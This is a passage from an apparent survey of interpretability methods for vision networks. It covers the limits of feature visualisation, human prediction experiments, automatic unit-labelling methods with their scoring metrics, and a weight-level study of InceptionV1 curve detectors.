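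One possible explanation is that optimised images are unlike the training data. This was checked by recomputing s_same and s_diff on two other collections of photographs, one containing only things outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, unfamiliar photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. Either unfamiliarity isn't the cause, or optimised images are much further from the training data than these photographs.

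The conclusion is broader than the measurement supports. The correlation compares each channel position by position (the largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions), so it treats the same feature in two places as two different features. Photographs are often composed alike, with a subject in the middle or sky at the top, but an optimised image with eyes and fur scattered over the frame lacks this layout. That could lower its score to 0 even if it excited the right channels. The control collections can't rule this out because they also consist of photographs. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

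The test also covers only class units, at the end of the network. It doesn't show whether the picture for a curve detector in mixed3b, with far fewer layers before it, has the same problem. A high score also wouldn't prove that a picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass but whose picture shows cows on grass, because cows and grass appear together in the training photographs. The picture would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

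### What a maximum can guarantee

The theorems assume a perfect optimiser in order to test whether better optimisation could solve the problem. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activations. The user may then apply any rule to this information to predict the unit's activation on every other image. The rule's error is its largest error on any single image.

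One can always predict the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks. For every rule and every unit, some other unit has the same two images and the same two activations, and the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range.

A slightly tilted version of the pair of functions in the proof shows why. Each image is a single pixel x. One unit's activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.5, then to 1 at x = 1. Another unit's activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.5, then to 1 at x = 1. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5 their activations are 0.01 and 0.99, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. A small ReLU network can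 compute either function.

The table shows what changes if the user knows something about the unit beforehand. "No" means that no rule comes with a guarantee.

| What the user knows about the unit | Predict its activation? | Tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
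| It is monotone (brightening a pixel always pushes it the same way, if at all) | No | No |
| It is convex (between two images it never rises above a straight line) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, over several pixels | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, over one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

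The failure for weighted sums is surprising because the best image for a linear filter is supposed to be a picture of the filter. It happens because pixel values are limited. For example, a unit that computes a·x_1 + (1 − a)·(1 − x_2), with a between 0 and 1, has its maximum activation of 1 at x = (1, 0) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 1), whatever the value of a. At (1, 1) the activation is a, which the user has no way of knowing. The optimum pushes every pixel to its limit, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Fixing the image's norm instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the image could make prediction reliable for such units.

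These results concern the worst case. The theorems prove that every unit has a misleading counterpart, not that training tends to produce one. Even the version for trained networks allows any training data, so the counterpart may need data quite unlike ImageNet. People predict some units' responses from optimised images better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because their guesses may happen to suit the units that training actually produces. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often that happens. They found some preliminary support for the idea that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 InceptionV1 units, people did worse on those where the ascent changed direction more sharply in its first steps (rank correlation −0.36), but a measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relation to their performance.

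### Honest networks and combined methods

Researchers mostly study networks that nobody designed to deceive them, so the switch and the fine-tuning attacks needn't concern someone working on the published InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues say that such manipulation may rarely be plausible and present their constructions mainly as proof that it can be done. The attacks do matter to a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide. The layer-by-layer comparison and the theorems matter even when nobody intends to deceive, because the comparison used an unaltered network and the theorems don't depend on anyone's intentions.

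Practitioners can also point out that they seldom rely on one picture. The case for curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, also draws on photographs, artificial curves and weights. This makes the theorems much less relevant in practice, since they assume a user who sees only images at the two extremes of a unit's activation. Adding the five or ten photographs that activate the unit most wouldn't be enough, because two units can share those and respond differently to every other image. Weights and photographs from the whole range of activations would help more.

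Combining methods doesn't remove the concern raised by the layer-by-layer comparison, however. Even if photographs and weights establish what a unit detects, the optimised image may still excite it by a different route. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm. The work on the fur unit in mixed4a followed that order and used photographs to confirm.

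## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's response

Geirhos and colleagues proved that the images that activate a unit most and least need not show how it responds to any other image. Their theorems don't establish how much people learn from such images about the units that training produces. Researchers have measured this with the two-alternative forced choice, a method from the psychology of perception.

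In each trial, a participant sees two new photographs, called queries, one of which excites the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant has to pick the one that excites it strongly. The screen also shows reference images, usually nine on one side that excite the unit strongly and nine on the other that excite it least. If the strong references all show stripes and the weak ones show open sky, a photograph of a zebra is a better choice than one of a beach. Participants don't need to know what a neural network is, and the instructions for lay people describe the strong references as a computer program's favourite images.

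Random guessing is right 50% of the time, but this isn't always the right baseline, because people may do better than 50% without learning anything from the references. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

### Photographs against optimised images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the task to compare images optimised using the 2017 recipe with ImageNet photographs, which they had intended only as a simple baseline. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units from all nine blocks of InceptionV1. They scored close to 50% without references, 82% with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also more confident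 and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. With one strong reference and no weak ones, participants scored 73% when the reference was a photograph and 64% when it was an optimised image. With nine strong and nine weak references, they scored 91% for photographs and 72% for optimised images. Participants in the first experiment scored 82% with the same number of optimised images, so the exact figures depend on the units and participants. The 13 lay participants in the second experiment did about as well as the experts.

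Sceptics had suspected that published visualisations look clear because researchers choose the clearest units. Borowski and colleagues included nine units selected for being easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, and they still did better with photographs than with feature visualisations.

One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. The optimised images also excited the units roughly ten times as much as the reference photographs did. Stopping the optimisation early removed this difference, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

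In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 people and nine of the original units. Those who saw photographs scored 84%, and those who saw optimised images scored 65%. Mostly the same team ran both studies, so this isn't an independent replication, but it used far more participants and a less controlled setting.

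### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimised images could still argue that the task doesn't measure the images' main benefit, which is to separate what causes a unit's response from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim with a different pair of queries.

In one experiment, participants see two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. The square is placed to keep the unit's activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants have to pick the copy that still excites the unit more. If the unit responds to eyes, the squares might cover a dog's paws in one copy and its eyes in the other. A participant who believes the unit detects dogs in general would have little basis for choosing.

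Five groups of 50 people took a test on 18 units of InceptionV1, each group with different references. People scored 60% with no references and 67% with optimised images. They scored between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. By the survey's definition, every kind of reference had a utility of about 7 percentage points. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

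Two simple rules that ignore the references score 63%: choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible, and choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. The references therefore added only about 4 points to what someone could score by guessing sensibly without them.

The test itself may explain part of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't precisely cover a small or oddly shaped feature, and for some photographs the two copies gave similar activations. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between the activations, and it also varied between units. People did well on a unit in mixed5a that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most units they were at or just above chance.

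Fel and colleagues used the covering task to test MACO's class pictures on people, and one of their four groups saw no pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that accuracy depended significantly on both the network and the visualisation method. With class outputs, participants can more easily solve the task by recognising an object, because if a picture suggests a goldfish, they can choose the copy in which the fish is visible.

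### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to whole photographs and applied the original task to nine networks. They ranged in size from InceptionV1 to a ConvNeXt with 89 million weights, about 13 times as many. The study covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and no network was easier to predict than InceptionV1. Photographs also helped more than optimised images in every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test optimised images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

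For each kind of reference, 30 people judged each unit. If the true accuracy for a unit is 80%, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. The study is therefore much more useful for comparing networks than for ranking individual units.

The 80% figure comes from queries at the two extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme queries on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained to match images with text. They kept the same references but took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and made the weak queries correspondingly less extreme. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimised images. The researchers didn't test optimised images at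 the 95th or 85th percentile.

An image at the 99th percentile is still an unusually strong stimulus, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs excite the unit more. Units that were easy to predict with extreme query images were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one feature at the very top of its range and to another just below it, because the references would illustrate the wrong feature. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate cluster at the top. They concluded that the harder queries probably involve the same behaviour. This evidence is weak because two features can produce overlapping ranges of activation. For instance, the unit that computes max(a·x, b·x) could switch from responding to lines to responding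 to edges without any gap in its activations.

### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people are too expensive to run on every unit in a network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units they count in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic scores. They first tried two measures themselves, how tightly a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image and how rarely the unit was active, but neither predicted how well people would do.

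*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that uses a measure of how similar two images look, instead of asking a person which query goes with the references. The paper applies the score to far more networks than the nine in the earlier study. According to the summary in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the scores correlate with people's accuracy, and networks differ mainly in how many very hard units they have, which the summary links to superposition. An automatic score that imitates people's choices can inherit any flaw in the task that produced those choices.

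### Choosing by elimination

One such flaw had already come up in interviews after the first experiments. A few participants told Borowski and colleagues that they sometimes looked for the query that resembled the weak references and chose the other one. If the weak references and one query all show corn, a participant can correctly choose the other query without knowing what excites the unit.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this strategy helps. For two networks from the 2023 study, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so anyone relying on them should score 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The effective chance level was therefore above 50% and differed between the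 networks.

The 2023 study had given the ResNet-50 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which leaves about 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and so reverses their order. But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. Suppose that people recognise the feature in a share u of trials and choose by elimination in the rest, where they are right with probability b. Their accuracy s is then

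s = u + (1 − u)·b

which gives u = (s − b) / (1 − b). For the ResNet-50, u is 0.23 / 0.40, or about 0.58, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264 / 0.464, or about 0.57. By this measure the two networks are practically equal.

Either way, the raw scores from 2023 are no longer a sound basis for ranking networks. The finding that photographs help more than optimised images is less affected. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, photographs were also better when participants saw no weak references and so could not use this kind of elimination.

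Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong query. In both, the references are a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. In the first task, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers tested directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, so the results do not directly apply to single units in InceptionV1.

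Colin and colleagues score a click by comparing the heatmap's value at that point with its values elsewhere in the photograph. A click on a point exactly at the average scores 0.5. In a photograph where 80% of the pixels lie below the average, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and the maximum of 1. They treat 0.5 as the chance level, but someone who clicked at random on that photograph would average only 0.35. Median scores for the six networks ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. The heatmaps are estimates, and computing them a different way lowered every score but broadly kept the order of the networks.

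### What a correct answer shows

People can choose the right query even when they are wrong about what the unit detects. For example, photographs that strongly excite a feather detector mostly show birds, so a participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will correctly choose a bird over a teapot. The covering task can expose this mistake, for instance if one square hides the plumage and the other hides the beak. This may be one reason people score lower on it.

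Neither task tests how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. Both also leave most of a unit's range untested, since even the hardest queries in the 2023 study came from the 85th percentile.

Zimmermann and colleagues defend the original task by arguing that it closely mirrors how researchers use these images. A researcher looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly, forms an idea of what they have in common, and expects the unit to respond to it elsewhere. The task tests that expectation on new photographs, whereas judging whether a picture looks convincing does not.

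There is good evidence that people's impressions are a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict a unit's response. When Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive the optimised images seemed as explanations of photographs, the ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. In the 2023 study, people who felt confident with photographs were usually more accurate, but with optimised images this held for at most two networks. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident in their descriptions of features from the DINOv2 network, although that network had the lowest score on the clicking task.

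Asking people to predict a unit's response is therefore a stricter test than asking whether an explanation convinces them, but a failure can be more informative than a success. People could score 92% at the extremes with any of several wrong descriptions of a unit. The near-chance scores at the 99th percentile are clearer evidence that, for those two networks, optimised images gave people almost no help in predicting responses that were still among the strongest 1%.

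## Labelling units by their responses to natural images

Dataset examples are natural images, or crops of them, that a researcher picks because a unit responds to them at a stated strength. These are the photographs that helped people most in the prediction experiments. To find them, the researcher passes a large collection of images through the network and sorts them by the unit's activation, which requires no optimisation. The researcher then usually names what the top 5 to 15 have in common.

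The images that activate a unit most strongly, like an optimised image, may not show what it usually detects. Suppose a unit outputs about 10 for dogs' faces, about 4 for car fronts and 0 for everything else, and the collection contains 300 dogs' faces and 3,000 car fronts. The top 15 images all show dogs, which suggests the label "dog face", but car fronts make up 10 of every 11 images that activate the unit and contribute 80% of its total activation. Someone who sampled from the whole range of activations would conclude that the unit mainly detects cars.

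Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, tested whether a unit's label still fits images that activate the unit less strongly. In two real networks, they took the units that seemed easiest to interpret and drew images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels mostly fitted the images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. Colour labels continued to fit better than object labels.

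Some of this decline is unavoidable. If 50 photographs in a collection of 50,000 show goldfish, the top 1% for even a perfect goldfish detector includes 450 photographs without goldfish. A perfect detector would hardly respond to those 450, so a sample across the range is informative only if the activations are shown next to the images.

### Network Dissection

Naming thousands of units by eye is slow, and the names depend on who is looking. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming with Broden, a collection of photographs whose pixels are already labelled. Broden combines several older datasets and covers 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, as well as scenes and materials. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

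The method first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activations at all positions. It then sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed. A deep layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, so the program enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the image, filling in the gaps by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, M_k(x) for unit k and image x. If L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

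IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as c, such as colours or objects. The unit takes the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

Ten images of 100 × 100 pixels contain 100,000 pixels, so the unit's masks cover 500 of them. If cats cover 4,000 pixels and 400 of the unit's 500 lie on them, the union is 500 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,100 pixels, and the score for "cat" is 400 / 4,100, or about 0.098. If grass covers 10,000 pixels and 50 of the unit's other 100 lie on it, "grass" scores only 50 / 10,450, or about 0.005, so the unit is labelled a cat detector.

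The threshold fixes the size of a unit's masks, which limits its score. The unit with 80% of its active pixels on cats scored 0.098, but it could have scored at most 500 / 4,000 = 0.125. For the same reason, a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't reach the 0.04 cut-off even if every active pixel falls on it. The cut-off is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that changing it changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

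They also asked people to check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units for which people had already agreed on a description, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels that people had written. The gap is widest in the first layer because Broden has few words for simple patterns. In other layers, the automatic label sometimes described the same images differently, such as "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

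A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs, and so never given colour as input, had almost no units that matched a colour. This suggests that the labels track something learned in training. They also describe individual units rather than the layer as a whole, since Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer distinct concepts after replacing the units with random combinations of them.

### Combining concepts

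A single word describes some units poorly. For example, one unit in mixed4e of a version of InceptionV1 trained on places responded to both horses and dogs. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept Network Dissection's score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The program combines the concepts' pixel masks with the same operators and measures the overlap as before.

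There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. At each step, the search extends each of the ten best formulas found so far by one concept and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in their setting would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations and notes that a beam search may miss the best formula.

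For example, suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels. Concept A covers 50 of them, concept B covers the other 50, and concept X covers 30 from each half. None of the three covers any inactive pixels. Alone, X scores 0.6, while A and B each score 0.5. A search that keeps only the best formula keeps X and extends it to "X OR A", which scores 0.8, so it never tries "A OR B", which scores 1.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this rise comes from having more formulas to choose from, because the search can always keep a shorter one. Individual cases are more persuasive. Unit 106's one-concept label, "bullring", scored 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

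Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% combined their concepts meaningfully and 31% were polysemantic. This split depends on whether the reader notices what the listed concepts share. For example, the concepts in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, and a reader who missed this would have counted the unit as polysemantic.

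These formulas describe only the pixels above the threshold, the top 0.5%. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead cluster a unit's activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each. In the example of dogs' faces and car fronts, this could give the unit one label for activations near 10 and another for activations near 4.

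### Descriptions without labelled pixels

Labelling pixels by hand is laborious, and a formula can't express everything a unit responds to. For example, one unit in a scene classifier responds to grass only when animals are nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes such descriptions in ordinary English.

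MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that excite it most, with the active regions marked. If E is this set of regions and d is a possible description, the score is

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term penalises vague descriptions. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "dog snouts" has 0.1 and 0.001. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, "animals" scores −1.15 and "dog snouts" scores −0.92. An ordinary captioning system, which uses only the first term, would choose "animals".

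To estimate the two probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks and trained two models on them. They tested MILAN on networks left out of the training. On a scale that measures how close two texts are in meaning, its agreement with people's descriptions ranged from 0.31 to 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Logical formulas scored 0.03 or less, perhaps partly because people don't write descriptions as formulas. MILAN's errors include calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and describing a unit that responds to dogs' faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. The test compares MILAN with people who saw only the top 15 images for each unit, so it can't detect a mistake that both make about how the unit responds to other images. Hernandez and colleagues call it a sanity check, not direct evidence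 that the descriptions are reliable.

CLIP-Dissect labels units using CLIP, the model that matches images with text, so it requires no labelled pixels or descriptions of units. CLIP first scores how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection. The program then records the unit's average activation on each image. Finally, it picks the word that best fits the images that activate the unit most, using a version of MILAN's score that weights the top 100 images almost equally and gives the rest no weight. The method works with any word list, and Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took about 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

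CLIP-Dissect measured its accuracy on the units of the final layer, where the correct label is the name of the class. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it labelled 95% of the units correctly. With an image collection that contained no pictures of birds or dogs, it still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units and the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units.

Final-layer units are the easiest to label, because each is trained to match a class whose name is on the list. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, two evaluators gave the labels an average score of 0.655, where 1 means a label fits most of the ten images that activate the unit most strongly and 0.5 means it fits about half. Scores were lowest in the middle layers. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect tended to name an object that usually comes with a pattern, rather than the pattern itself. It labelled a unit that probably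 detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes such mistakes harder to avoid.

If most of the striped things in a fixed collection of photographs are zebras, it may be impossible to tell from the collection whether a unit responds to zebras or to stripes. MAIA, a "multimodal automated interpretability agent" from 2024, runs its own experiments on a unit instead of applying one fixed procedure. Such an agent could test the label "zebra" by giving the network images of a striped shirt and a zebra painted plain grey.

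### A whisker detector labelled as a cat

A labelling method can mislabel a unit even when its calculations are correct. Network Dissection matches unit 372 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer best with "cat", but researchers who inspected the unit concluded that it appears to detect whiskers that point left. In the same layer, many units that look like curve or boundary detectors have weak matches with whole objects, which such an early layer seems unlikely to recognise.

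The whisker unit could get its label in the same way as the unit in the pixel example. A pixel on a whisker usually carries the label "cat", and no other concept in Broden overlaps as well with the active pixels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit won't score well if it detects something missing from Broden. The whisker unit is a worse case because it gets a plausible but wrong label. Adding "whisker" to the list would not fully solve the problem, since Broden merges labels that differ only in words such as "left" or "top".

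*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) makes it easier to extend the list of concepts. It uses a model instead of people to mark where each concept appears, and users can add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. Users still have to think of a concept, such as left-pointing whiskers, before the program can find it.

Overlap is also only a correlation, so units that respond to cats, to whiskers or to the fur beside the whiskers could all get the same label. An experimenter could separate some of these possibilities by mirroring a photograph of a cat in profile whose visible whiskers point left. A cat detector should respond about as strongly to the mirrored photograph, but a detector for left-pointing whiskers should respond much less.

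### Scores that can't tell a good label from a bad one

Even when the list contains the right label, the method needs a score that ranks it highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores. Its opening example has six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

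| Label | Recall: share of active images that fit the label | Precision: share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

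Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing labels test, they delete the right label for a unit from about half of the images that have it. In the extra labels test, they add the label to randomly chosen images until about twice as many have it. Either change makes the label worse, so the score should fall. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulated units that match their label perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which each of several common scores fell.

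| Score | After deleting half the labels | After doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on 10 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest, and the right label covers exactly those 10. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, is then 100%. If the label also covers 10 other images, accuracy is still 99.9%, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. The mean activation difference is the unit's average output on images with the label minus its average on images without it. If the label covers only 5 of the 10 images that activate the unit, the average is still 1 on images with the label and only 5 / 9,995 on the rest, so the difference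 falls from 1 to 0.9995.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC, the last two of which combine precision and recall. Passing is a minimum requirement. In a further comparison on units whose correct label is known, correlation best separated correct labels from wrong ones.

These results weaken some of the evidence for the labelling methods. Showing people a unit's strongest images and asking whether a label fits them measures recall, which can't penalise a label for being too broad. Raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in a test of this kind, and CLIP-Dissect was evaluated the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the forced-choice experiments on nine networks as a version of AUC, which is roughly the chance that a label picks out the active image from a pair with one active and one inactive image. MAIA's developers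 used generated images and a form of mean activation difference, a measure that favours labels that are too narrow. If they generate images of dogs to test the label "dog", the score would be the same whether or not the unit also responds to cats.

### Guarantees for labels, and their conditions

All of these scores come from a limited sample of images, and another sample might favour another label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive limits on the resulting error in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat labelling as the reverse of training, because it involves searching for a concept that matches a given unit rather than a network that matches a given concept. This lets them apply results on how well a network generalises from its training data.

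Their first guarantee needs a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently from the same distribution. With n images, a list of |C| concepts and a permitted failure rate δ, let

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within r of its true score, meaning its score on unlimited images. The chosen label's true score is therefore at most 2r below that of the best label on the list. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the chosen label's true score is within about 0.046 of the best.

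An r of 0.046 is too large to separate some labels. In the rare-concept example, the perfect label and one twice as broad differed in accuracy by only 0.001. IoU would separate the two, but its n counts only the images that activate the unit or contain the concept. With 200 such images, r rises to about 0.16, four times Network Dissection's cut-off. Counting pixels instead of images doesn't solve this, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

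A second guarantee concerns the stability of the labels. Yan and colleagues draw 100 new collections from the original one by sampling images with replacement, run the labelling method on each, and count how often it gives each label. They then report a set of labels, starting with the most frequent and adding more until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, the most frequent label came up in 79% of the runs on average for Network Dissection and 67% for CLIP-Dissect. On a ConvNeXt, the figures were 28% and 54%, so either method would often label a unit in that network differently if the sample of images changed slightly.

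Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound holds only if the right label is on the list and its true score exceeds every other label's by a fixed margin. If the margin is small compared with r, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent trials, although they all reuse the same original images and would share any bias in them. The whisker unit fails the first condition because its right label isn't in Broden, so it could be labelled "cat" in all 100 runs.

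## How InceptionV1 detects curves, read from its weights

A cat detector and a whisker detector need different weights, even though they may respond to many of the same photographs, so researchers can try to find out what a unit computes by reading the weights that lead to it. The most complete attempt concerns ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI studied for months. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries in a limited range of orientations, with a radius of around 60 pixels. An arc of that radius spanning the unit's 91-pixel-wide receptive field is slightly more than a quarter of a circle.

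The group chose curves partly because they fall between edges, which almost everyone accepts that image networks detect, and ears or faces, which many researchers doubt they detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can follow every connection back to the pixels.

### What excites the units

Images optimised for the ten units all show curves, with a different orientation for each unit. They still show curves when the optimisation includes the diversity term. This is good evidence against a second pattern that excites a unit about as strongly, but it doesn't rule out one that excites it weakly.

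To look for weaker patterns, the group examined unit 379 across its whole range. They recorded its value before the ReLU, which shows how far an inactive unit is from responding. This value averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. Randomly sampled image crops showed a clear progression across different values.

| Value before the ReLU | What the crops mostly show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
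| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

One member of the group then sorted more than 800 crops by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. The categories separated well by activation, and the strongest responses were reliably to curves. But strong responses are too rare to be a good guide to the unit's typical output. When the group weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output.

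The group suspects that much of the other 45% comes from faint curves that the labeller missed. To check this, they calculated how much each mixed3a unit contributed to unit 379's response to a crop, by multiplying the mixed3a unit's activation by its weight to unit 379. They then optimised an image for the resulting combination of units. For many crops labelled as unrelated, this image contained a subtle curve. Clocks are common among the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly, and the same check showed that it responds to their curves rather than to clocks as such. The check is probably somewhat biased towards curves, because the units with the largest weights mostly detect curves and lines themselves, so the 45% remains the weakest point in the evidence from photographs.

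### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Photographs aren't labelled with measurements of their curves, so the group also varied the curves directly. When they rotated photographs that strongly excite one unit, its activation fell off along a bell-shaped curve while the unit for the next orientation began to respond. The ten detectors are unevenly spaced and leave two large gaps, whereas even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill the gaps, as do directions that Gorton (2024) found with sparse autoencoders.

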